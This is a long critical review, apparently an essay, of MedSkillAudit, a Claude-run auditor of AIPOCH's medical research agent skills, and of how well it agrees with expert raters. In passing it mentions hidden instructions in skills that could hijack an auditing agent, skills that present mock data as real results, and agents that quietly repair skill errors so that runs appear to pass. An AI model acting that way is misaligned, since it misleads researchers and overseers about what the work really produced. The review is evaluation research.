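6. Claude scores each output out of 100. General qualities, such as correctness and conciseness, earn up to 40 points. Standards for the skill's category, such as the rigour of a search strategy, earn up to 60. The average is the mean dynamic score. Claude then applies the research gate.
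7. Claude puts the outputs and scores into a document for a person to review.
8. Claude calculates the final score and lists the repairs the skill needs.

Each gate has four requirements.

| Gate | Requirement | What fails a skill |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Stability | Crashes in more than 20% of runs, or software packages that conflict |
| Structural | Consistency | No name or description, or output formats that vary |
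| Structural | Determinism | Random numbers without a fixed seed, or loops that may never end |
| Structural | Security | Running a user's text as code, or openings for hidden instructions that hijack the agent |
| Research | Scientific integrity | Invented citations, sample sizes or p-values |
| Research | Practice boundaries | Direct diagnoses, or no medical disclaimer |
| Research | Method | Basic errors of reasoning, such as treating correlation as causation |
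| Research | Usable code | Generated code that cannot run |

A skill that passes both gates gets a final score:

final score = 0.4 × static score + 0.6 × mean dynamic score

A skill that scores 85 or more is rated Production Ready. A score of 75 to 84 means Limited Release, which AIPOCH describes as a monitored rollout, and 60 to 74 means Beta Only, for internal use. Any score below 60 means Reject.

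The category-specific marks make up 60% of the dynamic score, which is 60% of the final score, so they account for 36% of the total. Most of the final score measures general quality, so much of what makes the audit specific to medical research is in the research gate.

### Why a high score cannot offset a failed gate

Suppose a skill collects trials of a drug and puts their sample sizes and results in a table. It passes the structural gate with a static score of 82. Claude writes five requests, and the outputs score 88, 84, 71, 86 and 76, an average of 81. If the skill also passes the research gate, its final score is

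0.4 × 82 + 0.6 × 81 = 81.4

and it qualifies for Limited Release.

If the skill could not find one trial's sample size on the fifth request and made one up, Claude would lower that output's score from 76 to 56. The average would fall to 77 and the final score to 79.0, which would still mean Limited Release. Even a zero for that output would leave the skill with 72.3, enough for Beta Only. In a weighted average, four good tables can make up for one with invented data, so the research gate rejects the skill whatever its score.

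Hou and colleagues argue that such failures are a different kind of problem from mediocre work. This seems right, since a well-formatted table doesn't help a researcher who copies an invented sample size from it into a meta-analysis.

But a gate rejects a skill for a missing disclaimer just as it does for invented trial data. False alarms also add up across checks. If each of the eight checks wrongly fails 2% of sound skills, independently of the others, the audit rejects about 15% of sound skills.

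### What the audited skills were like

Hou and colleagues applied the audit to 75 skills, 15 from each of five categories: literature and evidence work, protocol design, data analysis, academic writing, and "other". They sampled the skills at random from four rounds of development by two teams, so the set included early drafts. Two experts also tried each skill, scored it out of 100 and assigned it a tier. The quality findings below come from the experts' consensus, not from the automated audit.

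The average score was 72.4. The experts rated 17 skills Production Ready, 15 Limited Release, 31 Beta Only and 12 Reject by consensus, so 57.3% fell below Limited Release. Protocol design averaged 86.2, academic writing 62.7, and the other three categories about 71. Because the sample deliberately included drafts, these results are weak evidence of what share of published skills is unready.

Instruction-only skills averaged 77.9, compared with about 70 for skills with scripts. Hou and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra ways code can fail. However, 12 of the 22 instruction-only skills were for protocol design, the highest-scoring category. If those 12 scored about the category average, the other ten averaged about 68, slightly below the skills with scripts. The type of task may therefore explain the whole difference.

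The lowest-scoring skill, a tool for forecasting research funding trends, received 40 points. It returned mock data as real results from an outside service. Another rejected skill, for finding grants, had undisclosed mock data written into its code. A third was supposed to test how robust a meta-analysis was, but its scripts folder was empty and its advertised functions did not exist.

A benchmark of the underlying model could not have revealed these faults, because they were in what the developers had built. A strong model might notice the fake data and warn the user, but a buyer could not learn from its benchmark score that the data were fake.

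In other cases, it is less clear whether the skill or the model was at fault. One skill, which looked for biological pathways that were unusually common in a list of genes, called the wrong software function and used gene annotations for the wrong species. If that code was already in the skill's files, only a test of the skill would find the error. If the model wrote the code during the run, a bioinformatics benchmark might have given some warning. The experts also rejected a writing skill partly for shallow output, which a weak model could also have caused.

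AIPOCH now lists a funding trend forecaster and a grant scout in its public library, presumably in repaired versions. The auditor normally saves its report in each skill's folder, so a researcher can check there for the report before installing either one.

### What three to seven requests can show

If a skill passes all seven independent, randomly chosen cases, its failure rate could still be as high as about 35%, according to the bound for audits without a failure. The bound rises to 45% for five cases and 63% for three. The audit gives the simplest skills the fewest requests, so their ratings rest on the least evidence.

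If a skill invents data in 5% of its outputs, the chance of seeing no invented data is 86% in three requests and 70% in seven. The research gate would usually miss this fault, however strict its rule, and would catch it about twice as often in a complex skill as in a simple one.

These figures are only a guide because Claude does not choose the requests at random. Deliberate edge cases may expose faults faster than ordinary use would. But Claude bases the requests on the skill's description, so it may never test a use that the developer did not think of.

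The requests also come without expected answers. Claude can easily tell that a script has crashed, but it may not know that a table of trials leaves out an important one. Hua and colleagues avoid this problem by checking every task's final answer with a program. Their full benchmark has 331 tasks, including 61 on abstract screening, although many are variants of the same question. Dong and colleagues plan similar checks for skills in biology and materials science, on problems supplied by specialists. Tasks like these take much more work to prepare, but the grading does not depend on what Claude knows.

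### Separating the skill from Claude

Claude runs the 22 instruction-only skills by reading the instructions and doing the task itself. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the dynamic test therefore measures a running Claude agent instead of fixed code. They plan to give the static score more weight for these skills.

The audit can credit a skill for work the model would have done equally well without it. Suppose Claude would average 80 on the requests without any skill. A skill that adds nothing would still get 48 points from the dynamic test and would need a static score of only 67.5 to qualify for Limited Release. The experts also judged outputs, so some of their high marks for protocol design may reflect the model's ability rather than the skill's contribution.

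*SkillEval* (2026) notes that a run may fail because of the skill, the model, the tool or the agent's set-up. It is equally unclear which of these is responsible when a run succeeds. AIPOCH also offers its skills for Codex, OpenClaw and other agent software, where the scores may not hold.

The remedy is to measure the skill effect with paired runs. Kevin, Raghavan and colleagues (2026) did this at the chip company NVIDIA in *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents*. Across 947 paired cases from 58 skills, having the skill raised the average of two accuracy measures by 0.18. The paper also found a rank correlation of only 0.14 between structural checks and an LLM judge's ratings across 145 skills, which is a reason for caution about static scores. The two may measure different qualities, but a buyer would need to know which predicts useful work.

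Runs with and without a skill need to be graded fairly. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026) reports gains of 5 to 22 points from about 500 public skills, mostly because agents followed the skills' instructions more closely. The comparison itself produces some of that gain, since an agent without the skill has never seen its instructions. For a medical skill, the correctness of the final analysis is a more useful measure than how closely the agent followed instructions.

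MedSkillAudit also has Claude grade its own runs. *AEVAL* (2026) describes how an agent can quietly fix a skill's error while running it, then pass the repaired output. AEVAL separates the agent that runs the skill from the grader and records every fix. When its developers tried this on real skills, some that had appeared to pass 100% of the time turned out to fail on the first attempt. AIPOCH tells Claude to record any script error and continue, which should catch some of these cases, but the same agent still runs the skill and grades the result.

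Skills that depend on an outside service have a similar problem. If Claude lacks the login details, AIPOCH instructs it to note this and simulate the expected output from the documentation. The audit then scores a simulated result, which could hide the kind of fault that got the funding forecaster rejected. Eleven of the 75 skills combined scripts with outside services, but the paper does not report how many of their runs Claude simulated.

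Some of the general software criteria were wrong for science. Under version 1.0, a data-analysis skill lost marks for stopping when it met a malformed sample label. Carrying on is helpful in most software, but in a statistical analysis it can corrupt the results without anyone noticing. Version 1.1.0 corrects this and two similar rules for data analysis and protocol design, but Hou and colleagues have not yet tested the corrections in a controlled experiment.

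### Who made the auditor

Twelve of the paper's 13 authors list AIPOCH as an affiliation, and the paper has no statement of competing interests. AIPOCH also publishes the auditor and the current versions of all 75 skills, and it describes its whole library as its own work. The company therefore has an interest in both the skills and the audit. The finding that most of the skills were not ready reflects poorly on them, but it also makes an auditor seem necessary.

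The versions used in the study are not public, which Hou and colleagues attribute to institutional rules on data. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat the study, but they can run the current auditor on the current skills. They should do so in an isolated environment. In April 2026, a security scan by Socket (*skill-auditor*, 2026) rated the auditor a medium risk because it reads untrusted skills, may run their scripts and writes modified files. The scan found no clear sign of malicious intent, but a malicious skill could contain instructions aimed at the agent auditing it.

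Nobody has shown that skills with higher audit scores are more useful to researchers. The lung-cancer experiment by Yao and colleagues compared using AIPOCH's package with using no skills, rather than comparing high-scoring skills with low-scoring ones.

### Other audits of scientific skills

Kassis and colleagues, all current or former employees of the company that maintains the 163-skill Scientific Agent Skills library, declare that interest and list the limits of each test of the library. Automated checks cover the header of every instruction file, and ten further structural checks cover only the 105 skills with scripts. Each of those 105 also has its own set of tests, but only 20 sets run automatically when somebody proposes a change. Maintainers are supposed to run the other 85 by hand before a release, but the library keeps no record of whether they did.

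Kassis and colleagues write that none of these checks establishes "that the procedure a skill documents is the right procedure". People review the scientific content, but unevenly, and outside contributions may get less attention. The team also has not measured whether agents choose the right skill, follow all its steps or behave the same way in different software.

The audit's security scan produced 988 findings, 34 of them critical, but such counts need interpretation. Of the critical findings, 28 came from rules that flag a skill for both reading a setting from the computer and contacting an outside service. Many legitimate skills do this when they use a password to log in to a database.

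Kassis and colleagues confirmed clear limits on use in only 10 of the 163 instruction files, although these included five of the nine files for clinical and regulatory skills. The library's front page has broader warnings, but an agent normally loads only the instruction file.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills for Healthcare*, found a similar gap in 557 public healthcare skills, only 163 of which stated any limits. They had GPT-5.4 classify each skill from its text and did not run any of them. By that classification, 307 skills could influence or drive clinical decisions, but only eight posed a critical technical risk. A skill that only produces text may give a patient harmful advice even if it needs no dangerous permissions.

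MedSkillAudit's research gate covers some of this risk by forbidding direct diagnoses and requiring disclaimers. But it exempts the "other" category, which would probably include a skill that helps patients monitor a disease. AIPOCH recommends the auditor for "any agent skill", so a developer might well use it on such a skill. Unsafe advice would lower the skill's score and might prompt a closer look, but would not automatically lead to rejection. *SkillAudit* (2026), a separate project with a similar name, builds safety tests for each skill from what that skill claims to do. It shows the results in a browser extension to people deciding whether to adopt the skill.

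Another approach is to audit every finished piece of work. *Agentic-J* (Johanns, Moor and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for analysing microscope images, with a separate checker that reviews each completed project. The checker cannot change files, but it marks each item on published checklists as pass, partial or fail and lists what to fix. This audit covers the user's actual data, which a test before release cannot do. But the checklists deal with reporting, such as software versions, settings and scale bars. In one demonstration, the agent's analysis missed half of the parasites whose host cells were dying. The agent itself documented the problem, but a project could meet every item on those checklists and still contain that error.

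## Whether that audit agreed with its expert reviewers

Hou and colleagues compared the scores and tiers that MedSkillAudit 1.0 gave the 75 skills with the consensus of their two experts, who also flagged high-risk failures. The experts had first rated each skill independently, so the agreement between them served as a human baseline.

| Measure | One expert against the other | Audit against the consensus |
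|---|---|---|
| ICC for scores (95% confidence interval) | 0.300 (0.080 to 0.490) | 0.449 (0.250 to 0.610) |
| Weighted kappa for tiers | 0.270 | 0.215 |
| Same tier | 28 of 75 (37.3%) | 22 of 75 (29.3%) |
| Same tier or one apart | 56 of 75 (74.7%) | 62 of 75 (82.7%) |

AIPOCH (2026), whose chief executive is one of the paper's authors, announced in June that the audit's evaluations had "aligned closely with expert reviewers".

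An ICC of 0.449 is usually considered fair or poor agreement. *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine* describes two common scales. On the first, values below 0.40 are poor and values from 0.40 to 0.59 are fair. On the second, all values below 0.50 are poor. The two experts' agreement with each other is poor on both scales. Researchers are supposed to apply these labels to the whole confidence interval, and the audit's interval runs from poor to good on the first scale.

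Hou and colleagues' better argument is that the audit agreed with the experts more than the experts agreed with each other. They conclude that a system that agrees with experts this closely can serve as a "credible surrogate rater" for a first check.

### The advantage of being compared with an average

The baseline ICC of 0.300 compares one expert with another, while the audit's ICC of 0.449 compares the audit with a consensus of two experts. Averaging two experts' ratings cancels some of their errors, so almost any competent rater will agree better with the average than with one expert.

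Suppose a single expert's scores have a variance of 1. An ICC of 0.30 means that 0.30 of that variance comes from differences between skills that all the experts see, and the other 0.70 is the expert's own error. Averaging two experts' scores leaves the shared part at 0.30 but halves the error to 0.35, so the averages have a variance of 0.65.

Now suppose a third expert, no better or worse than the first two, scores the same skills. These scores have a variance of 1, and their covariance with the averages is 0.30. For two sets of scores with the same mean, the ICC is twice the covariance divided by the sum of the variances:

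ICC = 2 × 0.30 ÷ (1 + 0.65) = 0.36

An equally good third expert would have an ordinary correlation of 0.30 ÷ √0.65, or 0.37. The audit's lead over such an expert is therefore about 0.09, rather than the 0.15 the published figures suggest.

| Comparison | ICC |
|---|---|
| One expert against the other (measured) | 0.30 |
| A third expert against the average of two (calculated) | 0.36 |
| The audit against the consensus (measured) | 0.45 |
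| A rater with no error against the average of two (calculated) | 0.63 |

The audit's confidence interval includes 0.36, 0.37 and even 0.30. The baseline is also uncertain. A third expert would reach about 0.10 against the average if the experts' true ICC were at the bottom of its interval, and about 0.56 if it were at the top. The audit may be somewhat better than a single expert at predicting the consensus, but this study is too small to show it.

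Better audits could score much higher than either figure in the study, because a rater who always gave the average score of a very large panel of similar experts could reach 0.63. The experts' agreement therefore isn't the "realistic reference ceiling" for an automated audit that Hou and colleagues call it.

(These calculations treat the consensus as a plain average, although 64% of the skills needed adjudication. The approximation seems reasonable. Given how far apart the experts were, averaging would produce consensus scores with a standard deviation of about 12.6 points, and the actual figure was 13.0.)

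The paper's other argument for the audit is that the audit's differences from the consensus had a standard deviation of 9.5 points, compared with 12.4 for the differences between experts. Both figures describe absolute differences, so they measure how much the gaps varied from skill to skill, not how large they were. For example, a rater who was exactly 40 points off every time would have a standard deviation of zero.

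The average gap is more informative. The experts differed from each other by 13.8 points on average. Going by the published figures, the audit differed from the consensus by about 11.4 points on average, and a third expert would differ by about 12.0. On this measure too, the audit seems to agree with the consensus about as closely as another expert would.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a fairer comparison in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. They leave out one human rater at a time, then measure how well that person and the language model each agree with the remaining raters. Both are compared with the same raters, so neither gains from averaging. The test requires at least three human raters and between 50 and 100 items, but Hou and colleagues had only two ratings per skill.

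Even with two experts, the researchers could have reported the audit's agreement with each one separately. The published variances suggest that these two ICCs would average about 0.38, which is the figure to compare with 0.30.

### Tiers and points

A hospital or research group will act on the tier. The audit matched the consensus tier on six fewer skills than the experts matched each other, but it came within one tier on six more. With only 75 skills, differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

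Kappa does not settle the matter either. With four tiers, a pair of verdicts one tier apart counts as two-thirds of a match, and a pair two tiers apart counts as one-third. If no pair was three tiers apart, both comparisons have the same total, 53 out of 75. The audit's lower kappa would then come entirely from a larger correction for chance. That would make sense if the consensus smoothed out extreme verdicts, because near misses would then be more likely by chance.

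Coming within one tier is also a generous standard, because a single tier separates internal use from a monitored rollout.

Bland–Altman analysis shows how large the disagreements were in points. It takes the difference between two scores for every item and calculates limits that should contain about 95% of those differences. The audit scored skills 1.4 points lower than the consensus on average, with limits of −29.0 and +26.2. (The reported standard deviation of 14.8 would give slightly wider limits, −30.4 and +27.6.)

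The near-zero average difference shows that the audit was neither harsh nor lenient overall, but its score for a particular skill could still be far from the experts' score. If the experts score a skill at 80, in the middle of Limited Release, the published limits allow an audit score anywhere from 51, a Reject, to the maximum of 100. Limited Release is ten points wide and Beta Only is fifteen. If the differences follow a bell curve, the audit would put a skill from the exact middle of Limited Release in the right tier about 26% of the time, and one from the middle of Beta Only about 39% of the time.

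The experts predicted each other's scores no better than the audit predicted theirs. If neither expert was consistently more generous, their differences imply limits of agreement of roughly 36 points either way. A developer who doubts an audit score would therefore learn little from asking one expert for a second opinion.

Audit scores ranged from 42.7 points below the expert consensus to 28.6 points above it. Hou and colleagues report that the very low audit scores arose when a skill failed a gate and dropped into the Reject range, although the experts, who tried it under controlled conditions, had rated it much higher. They report that the high ones arose when a skill earned audit points for a complete structure but the experts marked it down for shallow logic or for covering too few uses.

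### Agreement by type of skill

The overall ICC also hides large differences between the five categories, each with 15 skills.

| Category | ICC (95% confidence interval) | Weighted kappa | Average difference, audit minus consensus | Standard deviation of differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literature and evidence work | 0.551 (0.060 to 0.820) | 0.174 | −1.5 | 15.5 |
| Data analysis | 0.506 (−0.010 to 0.800) | 0.198 | +1.1 | 13.9 |
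| Other | 0.353 (−0.170 to 0.720) | 0.126 | −3.5 | 15.7 |
| Protocol design | 0.232 (−0.210 to 0.630) | 0.194 | −6.1 | 12.6 |
| Academic writing | −0.567 (−0.890 to −0.040) | −0.308 | +3.1 | 16.4 |

The paper's abstract mistakenly reports the strongest agreement for protocol design, with an ICC of 0.551. The results table lists that figure for literature and evidence work and gives protocol design 0.232, one of the lowest ICCs. The table is almost certainly right, because the text of the results matches it and the discussion describes protocol design as a problem. Anyone who read only the abstract would therefore trust the audit most in a category where agreement was among the weakest. AIPOCH's June press release still refers readers to the April preprint and mentions no correction.

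Protocol design also shows how an ICC can mislead. The audit's differences from the expert consensus varied less there than in any other category. Including the audit's harshness, its typical error was about 14 points, much the same as for data analysis and smaller than in the other three categories. The ICC was probably low because the experts gave most of these skills high marks, averaging 86.2, which left little real variation for the audit to detect. Ranking the categories by size of error would give quite a different order from ranking them by ICC.

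Hou and colleagues attribute the harshness to gates that penalised instruction-only skills the experts rated highly. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for the harshness itself is weak. The average difference of −6.1 points has a p-value of 0.033. They tested five categories, so a p-value that low would turn up in at least one of them about 15% of the time by chance.

In the three technical categories (literature work, protocol design and data analysis), scores from running the skill correlated more strongly with the consensus than scores from reading its files did. This supports giving the runs more weight.

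Agreement was worst for academic writing, where the negative ICC means that the audit tended to give lower scores to the skills that the experts preferred. Hou and colleagues trace this to two criteria. One, on academic tone, counts orderly paragraphs and standard scientific hedging as signs of machine-written text, whereas the experts saw them as good scientific style. The other, on efficiency, penalizes long outputs even when the document is supposed to be long.

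Someone could test that account by rescoring the 15 skills without the two criteria and checking whether the ICC rises. But Hou and colleagues go further and call the negative result "a diagnostic, not a failure". They suggest that experts judge a writing skill by its best output, while the audit runs several requests and finds failures that a spot check would miss.

It could be true, but the study gives little reason to believe it. If agreement with experts in four categories counts in the audit's favour, disagreement in the fifth counts against it, unless separate evidence shows that the experts were wrong. Hou and colleagues have no such evidence, and nobody ran the disputed skills many times to see whether those with low audit scores failed more often.

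Some of their own figures also fit the explanation badly. The experts gave writing skills the lowest average of any category and rejected five of the 15, so they were hardly dazzled by good samples. And the audit's scores in this category were slightly higher than the experts', which is odd for a rubric that supposedly punishes normal scientific prose. (It could have been harsh on the good skills and lenient on the bad ones.)

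A simpler possibility is that the experts' consensus was unreliable, since every writing skill needed adjudication. If two experts cannot agree on what makes a writing skill good, comparing the audit with their consensus is a poor test of the audit. The confidence interval also comes close to zero, so the relationship may be much weaker than −0.567. Until someone resolves this uncertainty, a researcher has no good reason to choose a writing skill by its version 1.0 score.

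None of these figures describes version 1.1.0, which AIPOCH now offers. Nobody has yet measured how well that version agrees with experts. It has no correction for academic writing, which Hou and colleagues plan to add in version 1.2.0. A new test should use new skills, because the results on these 75 helped shape the revised rules.

### How the experts rated the skills

The experts had no calibration session, in which raters score a few examples together and discuss their differences before starting. Hou and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to add one, along with annotated examples of each tier. Calibration would probably raise the baseline. If the experts' ICC rose to 0.60, a third expert would reach 0.67 against their average, and the audit would have to do much better than 0.449 to match that. The audit's figure might rise too, since the consensus would contain less noise.

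The paper also does not show what kind of disagreement calibration would have to fix. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating an ICC for consistency, which ignores a constant gap between raters, alongside the one for absolute agreement. If the consistency ICC is clearly higher, one rater is systematically more generous. Hou and colleagues report only absolute agreement and do not give the experts' average scores. A constant gap would be much easier to correct than a disagreement about which skills are better.

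A new expert replaced one of the two raters after the 45th skill. The skill numbers in the paper suggest that the first 45 covered literature work, protocol design and data analysis, and the last 30 covered academic writing and "other". If so, a different pair of experts rated the writing skills than rated the three technical categories, and the study cannot separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the new rater. This is another reason to be careful with the −0.567.

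The change also breaks ICC(2,1)'s assumption that the same raters score everything. *Systematic CT evaluation of reduction and hardware positioning*, a reliability study of heel fracture scans, used a two-way ICC because every rater had scored every subject. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) offers a method for cases where that isn't possible. The method draws several human ratings for each item, replaces one with the language model's, and checks whether agreement within the panel falls by more than a small margin. The raters can differ from item to item, but each item needs at least three human ratings, and about 100 items are often enough.

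Finally, the experts and the audit used the same rubric, so some of their agreement may come from applying the same rules, and both could miss any fault the rubric leaves out. Experts who judged the skills by their own standards would provide a more independent check, though they would probably agree with each other even less.

### Whether the audit rejected the right skills

An audit that decides which skills researchers may install can pass a bad skill or reject a good one. Hou and colleagues do not report a rate for either error.

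They report that all 12 skills with a Reject verdict received tiers that would prevent deployment, seven because they failed a gate and five because they scored below 60. They add that false alarms were too few to undermine the audit's practical use, but they give no number. That number matters because an audit that rejected all 75 skills would also have caught those 12. Some false alarms certainly occurred by the experts' standards, since failed gates pushed skills that the experts rated much higher into the Reject range.

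It is also doubtful that the audit itself scored all 12 below 60. Five of them were writing skills, which the experts scored 54 on average, compared with 67 for the other ten writing skills. The audit's average for all 15 was about 66, so if it had scored those five below 60, it must have given the other ten at least 69 on average. The audit and the experts would then both have rated the five lower than the ten on average. The reported differences are too small for disagreements within the two groups to outweigh that agreement and produce an ICC of −0.567.

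Either one of the published figures is wrong, or the statement describes the experts' consensus and so isn't evidence of what the audit detects. Even if the audit caught all 12, it could still miss up to 22% of such skills, the same bound that applies to any perfect record on 12 cases.

The experts' own verdicts on risk were also uncertain. For five of the 12 rejected skills, including the grant finder with undisclosed mock data in its code, the paper records the high-risk flag as "unclear".

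### Agreement and correctness

Even a better study of agreement would not show whether the audit's verdicts are right. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) distinguishes how often a model's answer matches the human answer from how often it matches the true answer, which may be unknown. Researchers often confuse the two. If two reviewers overlook the same statistical error, they agree perfectly but are both wrong, and an audit that correctly reports the error scores lower on agreement with them. *Measuring what matters in healthcare*, a guide to designing health questionnaires and similar instruments, states more generally that reliability statistics "are not evidence of validity".

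Agreement can still be a good guide to correctness when the humans are usually right. Omar and colleagues checked this on a set of photographs with known labels, which individual people had identified correctly 94% of the time. They tried 45 combinations of language model and prompt. Nine were at least as accurate as the people, and eight of those passed the agreement test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

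Nothing comparable is known about experts who rate research skills, and an ICC of 0.30 suggests that their individual verdicts contain a lot of error. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that when experts are split, even another expert will often miss the majority answer, so a weak rater can look as good as a strong one.

In one study, five radiologists labelled chest X-rays, and three other radiologists and several AI models then read the same images. One task was to spot medical devices, scored by F1, which combines the share of true cases found with the share of positive calls that were right. On images where at least four of the five agreed, the other three radiologists scored 0.98, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 scored more than 0.22 lower. Where the five split three to two, the other radiologists' score fell to 0.72 and the models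 averaged about 0.76. Judged only on the disputed images, the models would have seemed slightly better than the radiologists.

Hou and colleagues could apply this lesson to the data they already have. The two experts chose the same tier for 28 skills, and the audit's record on those 28 would be much more informative than its record on all 75. Elangovan and colleagues argue that an adjudicator's verdict is only one more expert opinion, so adjudication doesn't make the disputed cases certain.

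Measuring correctness requires skills with known faults. Researchers with no ties to AIPOCH could take 100 skills they have checked thoroughly and make a copy of each with one planted fault. The faults could include a script that substitutes invented data when a database doesn't respond, gene annotations for the wrong species, a reversed treatment effect, or cells from the same mouse counted as independent samples. The audit and at least three calibrated experts would then assess the versions without labels showing which were faulty, and no expert would see both versions of a skill. The results would be the share of each kind of fault that the audit caught and the share of sound versions that it rejected.

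Even if the second figure is low, many of the skills the audit rejects can be sound. Suppose the audit catches 90% of faulty skills and wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones. If 16% of submitted skills are faulty, which is the share the experts rejected in Hou and colleagues' sample, then 37% of the skills the audit rejects will be sound. With 100 faulty copies, a catch rate of 90% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 83% to 94%, which is precise enough to be useful. Auditing each copy several times would also show how often the audit gives different verdicts on the same files.

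Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so the study would need a second part. For each skill in a fresh set of published ones, researchers would run many tasks with known answers, both with and without the skill, and record how often the result was wrong. They could then check whether skills with higher audit scores led to fewer errors, and whether the audit predicted those errors better than a single expert did. If Production Ready skills failed as often as Beta Only ones, even tiers that every expert agreed with would not help a research group choose what to install.

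## Automated graders compared with physicians in other studies

MedSkillAudit reached an ICC of 0.449 and a weighted kappa of 0.215 against its experts. Most published figures for other LLM judges in medicine are much higher. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies from January 2023 to February 2026 in which a language model graded medical output. Some reported how closely the judge matched human experts.

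| Measure | Studies | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of verdicts that matched | 13 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Correlation between scores | 13 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

(The review's discussion puts the top kappa at 0.93, but its results give 0.88.)

MedSkillAudit's kappa is far below the lowest in the table. But the table probably overstates how well LLM judges agree with physicians. Its figures come from at most 36 of the 134 studies, and researchers whose judge agreed poorly with physicians had less reason to publish results that relied on it.

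The figures also depend on what researchers count as agreement. One judge in the review agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. The first standard is very easy to meet. Suppose three physicians answer yes/no questions and split on 40% of them. A judge that flips a coin will match at least one physician 70% of the time, on all of the split questions and half of the others. It will match the majority only 50% of the time.

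### Narrow questions and broad ones

Automated graders tend to agree with people most when they apply a detailed checklist and are given the correct facts. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested models as doctors' assistants that look things up in hospital records and question simulated patients. GPT-5.4 mini graded the replies on yes/no items, such as whether a reported value was correct, using the true values from the record. Its verdicts matched human verdicts on 95.4% of 3,864 items, and on more than 91% in every category. If GPT-5.4 mini and the humans each passed about 70% of the items, roughly the tested model's overall score, kappa would be about 0.89.

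However, the human verdicts came from trained annotators, not physicians, and every reply came from one model, GLM-5. The result is good evidence that a small model can apply a checklist as trained people do, but not that physicians would agree with its verdicts.

A yes/no format does not guarantee high agreement, even among physicians. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, wrote 30 yes/no criteria for each of 2,500 Chinese clinical cases. Groups of 90 and 45 physicians then applied the criteria to 11 models' answers on 250 of the cases, and each group made 82,500 decisions. *ClinConsensus* measured agreement with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0.5 for coin flips.

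The two groups' agreement averaged 0.772, ranging from 0.706 on Kimi K2.5's answers to 0.837 on DeepSeek V3.2's. Many of the disagreements involved answers that were broadly plausible but left something implicit, such as the follow-up plan or when a patient should seek emergency care. Even when a criterion is specific, physicians can disagree about whether an implicit answer meets it.

Agreement with the physicians averaged 0.759 for GPT-5.1 and 0.777 for Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. Both were about as close to the physicians as the two groups were to each other. Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 52,000 physician decisions, which raised its agreement to 0.826. The test answers came from models not used in the training, but they apparently concerned the same 250 cases, so the trained model may have learned how these physicians apply these particular criteria. An auditor of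 research skills would face new files and tasks every time, so the gain from such training might well be smaller.

The studies that Li and colleagues reviewed fit this pattern fairly well. An automated grader that checked individual statements in hospital summaries agreed with experts on 89% of 13,290 statements, while agreement on mental-health counselling was 73%. The lowest figure, 66%, came from a task that looks narrow, in which GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a link between biomedical terms was correct, too broad, too narrow or wrong. Evidently, how fine the distinctions are matters as well as the number of options.

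The grader in MedSkillAudit makes broad judgements without reference answers, so its modest agreement with experts is not surprising. AIPOCH could probably raise agreement by asking narrower questions, such as whether every citation exists and whether each sample size in a table matches the original paper. But those questions would not cover whether the analysis was worth doing, which expert reviewers are also expected to judge.

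### Judges compared with a second physician

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender et al., 2026) compared both LLM judges and individual physicians with a consensus of physicians. Five models answered 3,800 questions from German medical flashcards, and physicians marked the answers correct or incorrect. All ten physicians marked the same 200 questions. The average kappa between one physician and the consensus of the other nine was 0.709. The best of nine LLM judges, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.694 with the consensus of all ten.

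Both figures compare one rater with a consensus, so averaging gives the judge almost no advantage, whereas it did help MedSkillAudit in its comparison. The result does not extend to every model, since the other eight judges scored between 0.327 and 0.616. The task was also relatively easy to grade because the answers were short and the physicians had a reference answer on their screens.

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable result for automated graders, from a hospital in Johannesburg. Panels of two specialists diagnosed 300 inpatient cases from the full records and scored one AI-generated diagnosis per case from 1 to 5 on four measures. A jury of three models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1) scored the same AI diagnoses, and a second panel of physicians rescored 30 of them.

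| Measure | Correlation with first panel: jury | Correlation with first panel: second panel | Kappa with first panel: jury | Kappa with first panel: second panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| List of alternative diagnoses | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Clinical reasoning | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Patient safety | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

The jury did better on every measure, but its lead in kappa was small for diagnosis and safety. It gave scores about one point lower than the panels did on average, which reduces kappa but not rank correlation.

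The second panel's figures are also imprecise. With 30 cases, a 95% confidence interval around its correlation of 0.40 runs from roughly 0.05 to 0.66. Neither this panel nor the jury saw the patients' records, so they were compared on similar terms, but physicians with the records might have matched the first panel more closely. The study supports using a jury to compare a proposed diagnosis with an expert's, but MedSkillAudit has no expert's answer to compare with.

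### Rankings and self-preference

A buyer who only wants to know which tool is best needs an automated judge that ranks tools as physicians would. Feng and colleagues tested this by having three of the models in their OpenEvidence comparison judge the same pairs of answers that the physicians had rated. Each judge's verdicts produced a ranking of the four systems on each of the five measures. With six pairs of systems per measure, each judge had 30 pairs to put in the same order as the physicians did.

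| Judge | Average Kendall's tau with physicians | Pairs in the physicians' order (calculated, of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 19 |
| All three models as a jury | −0.067 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 12 |

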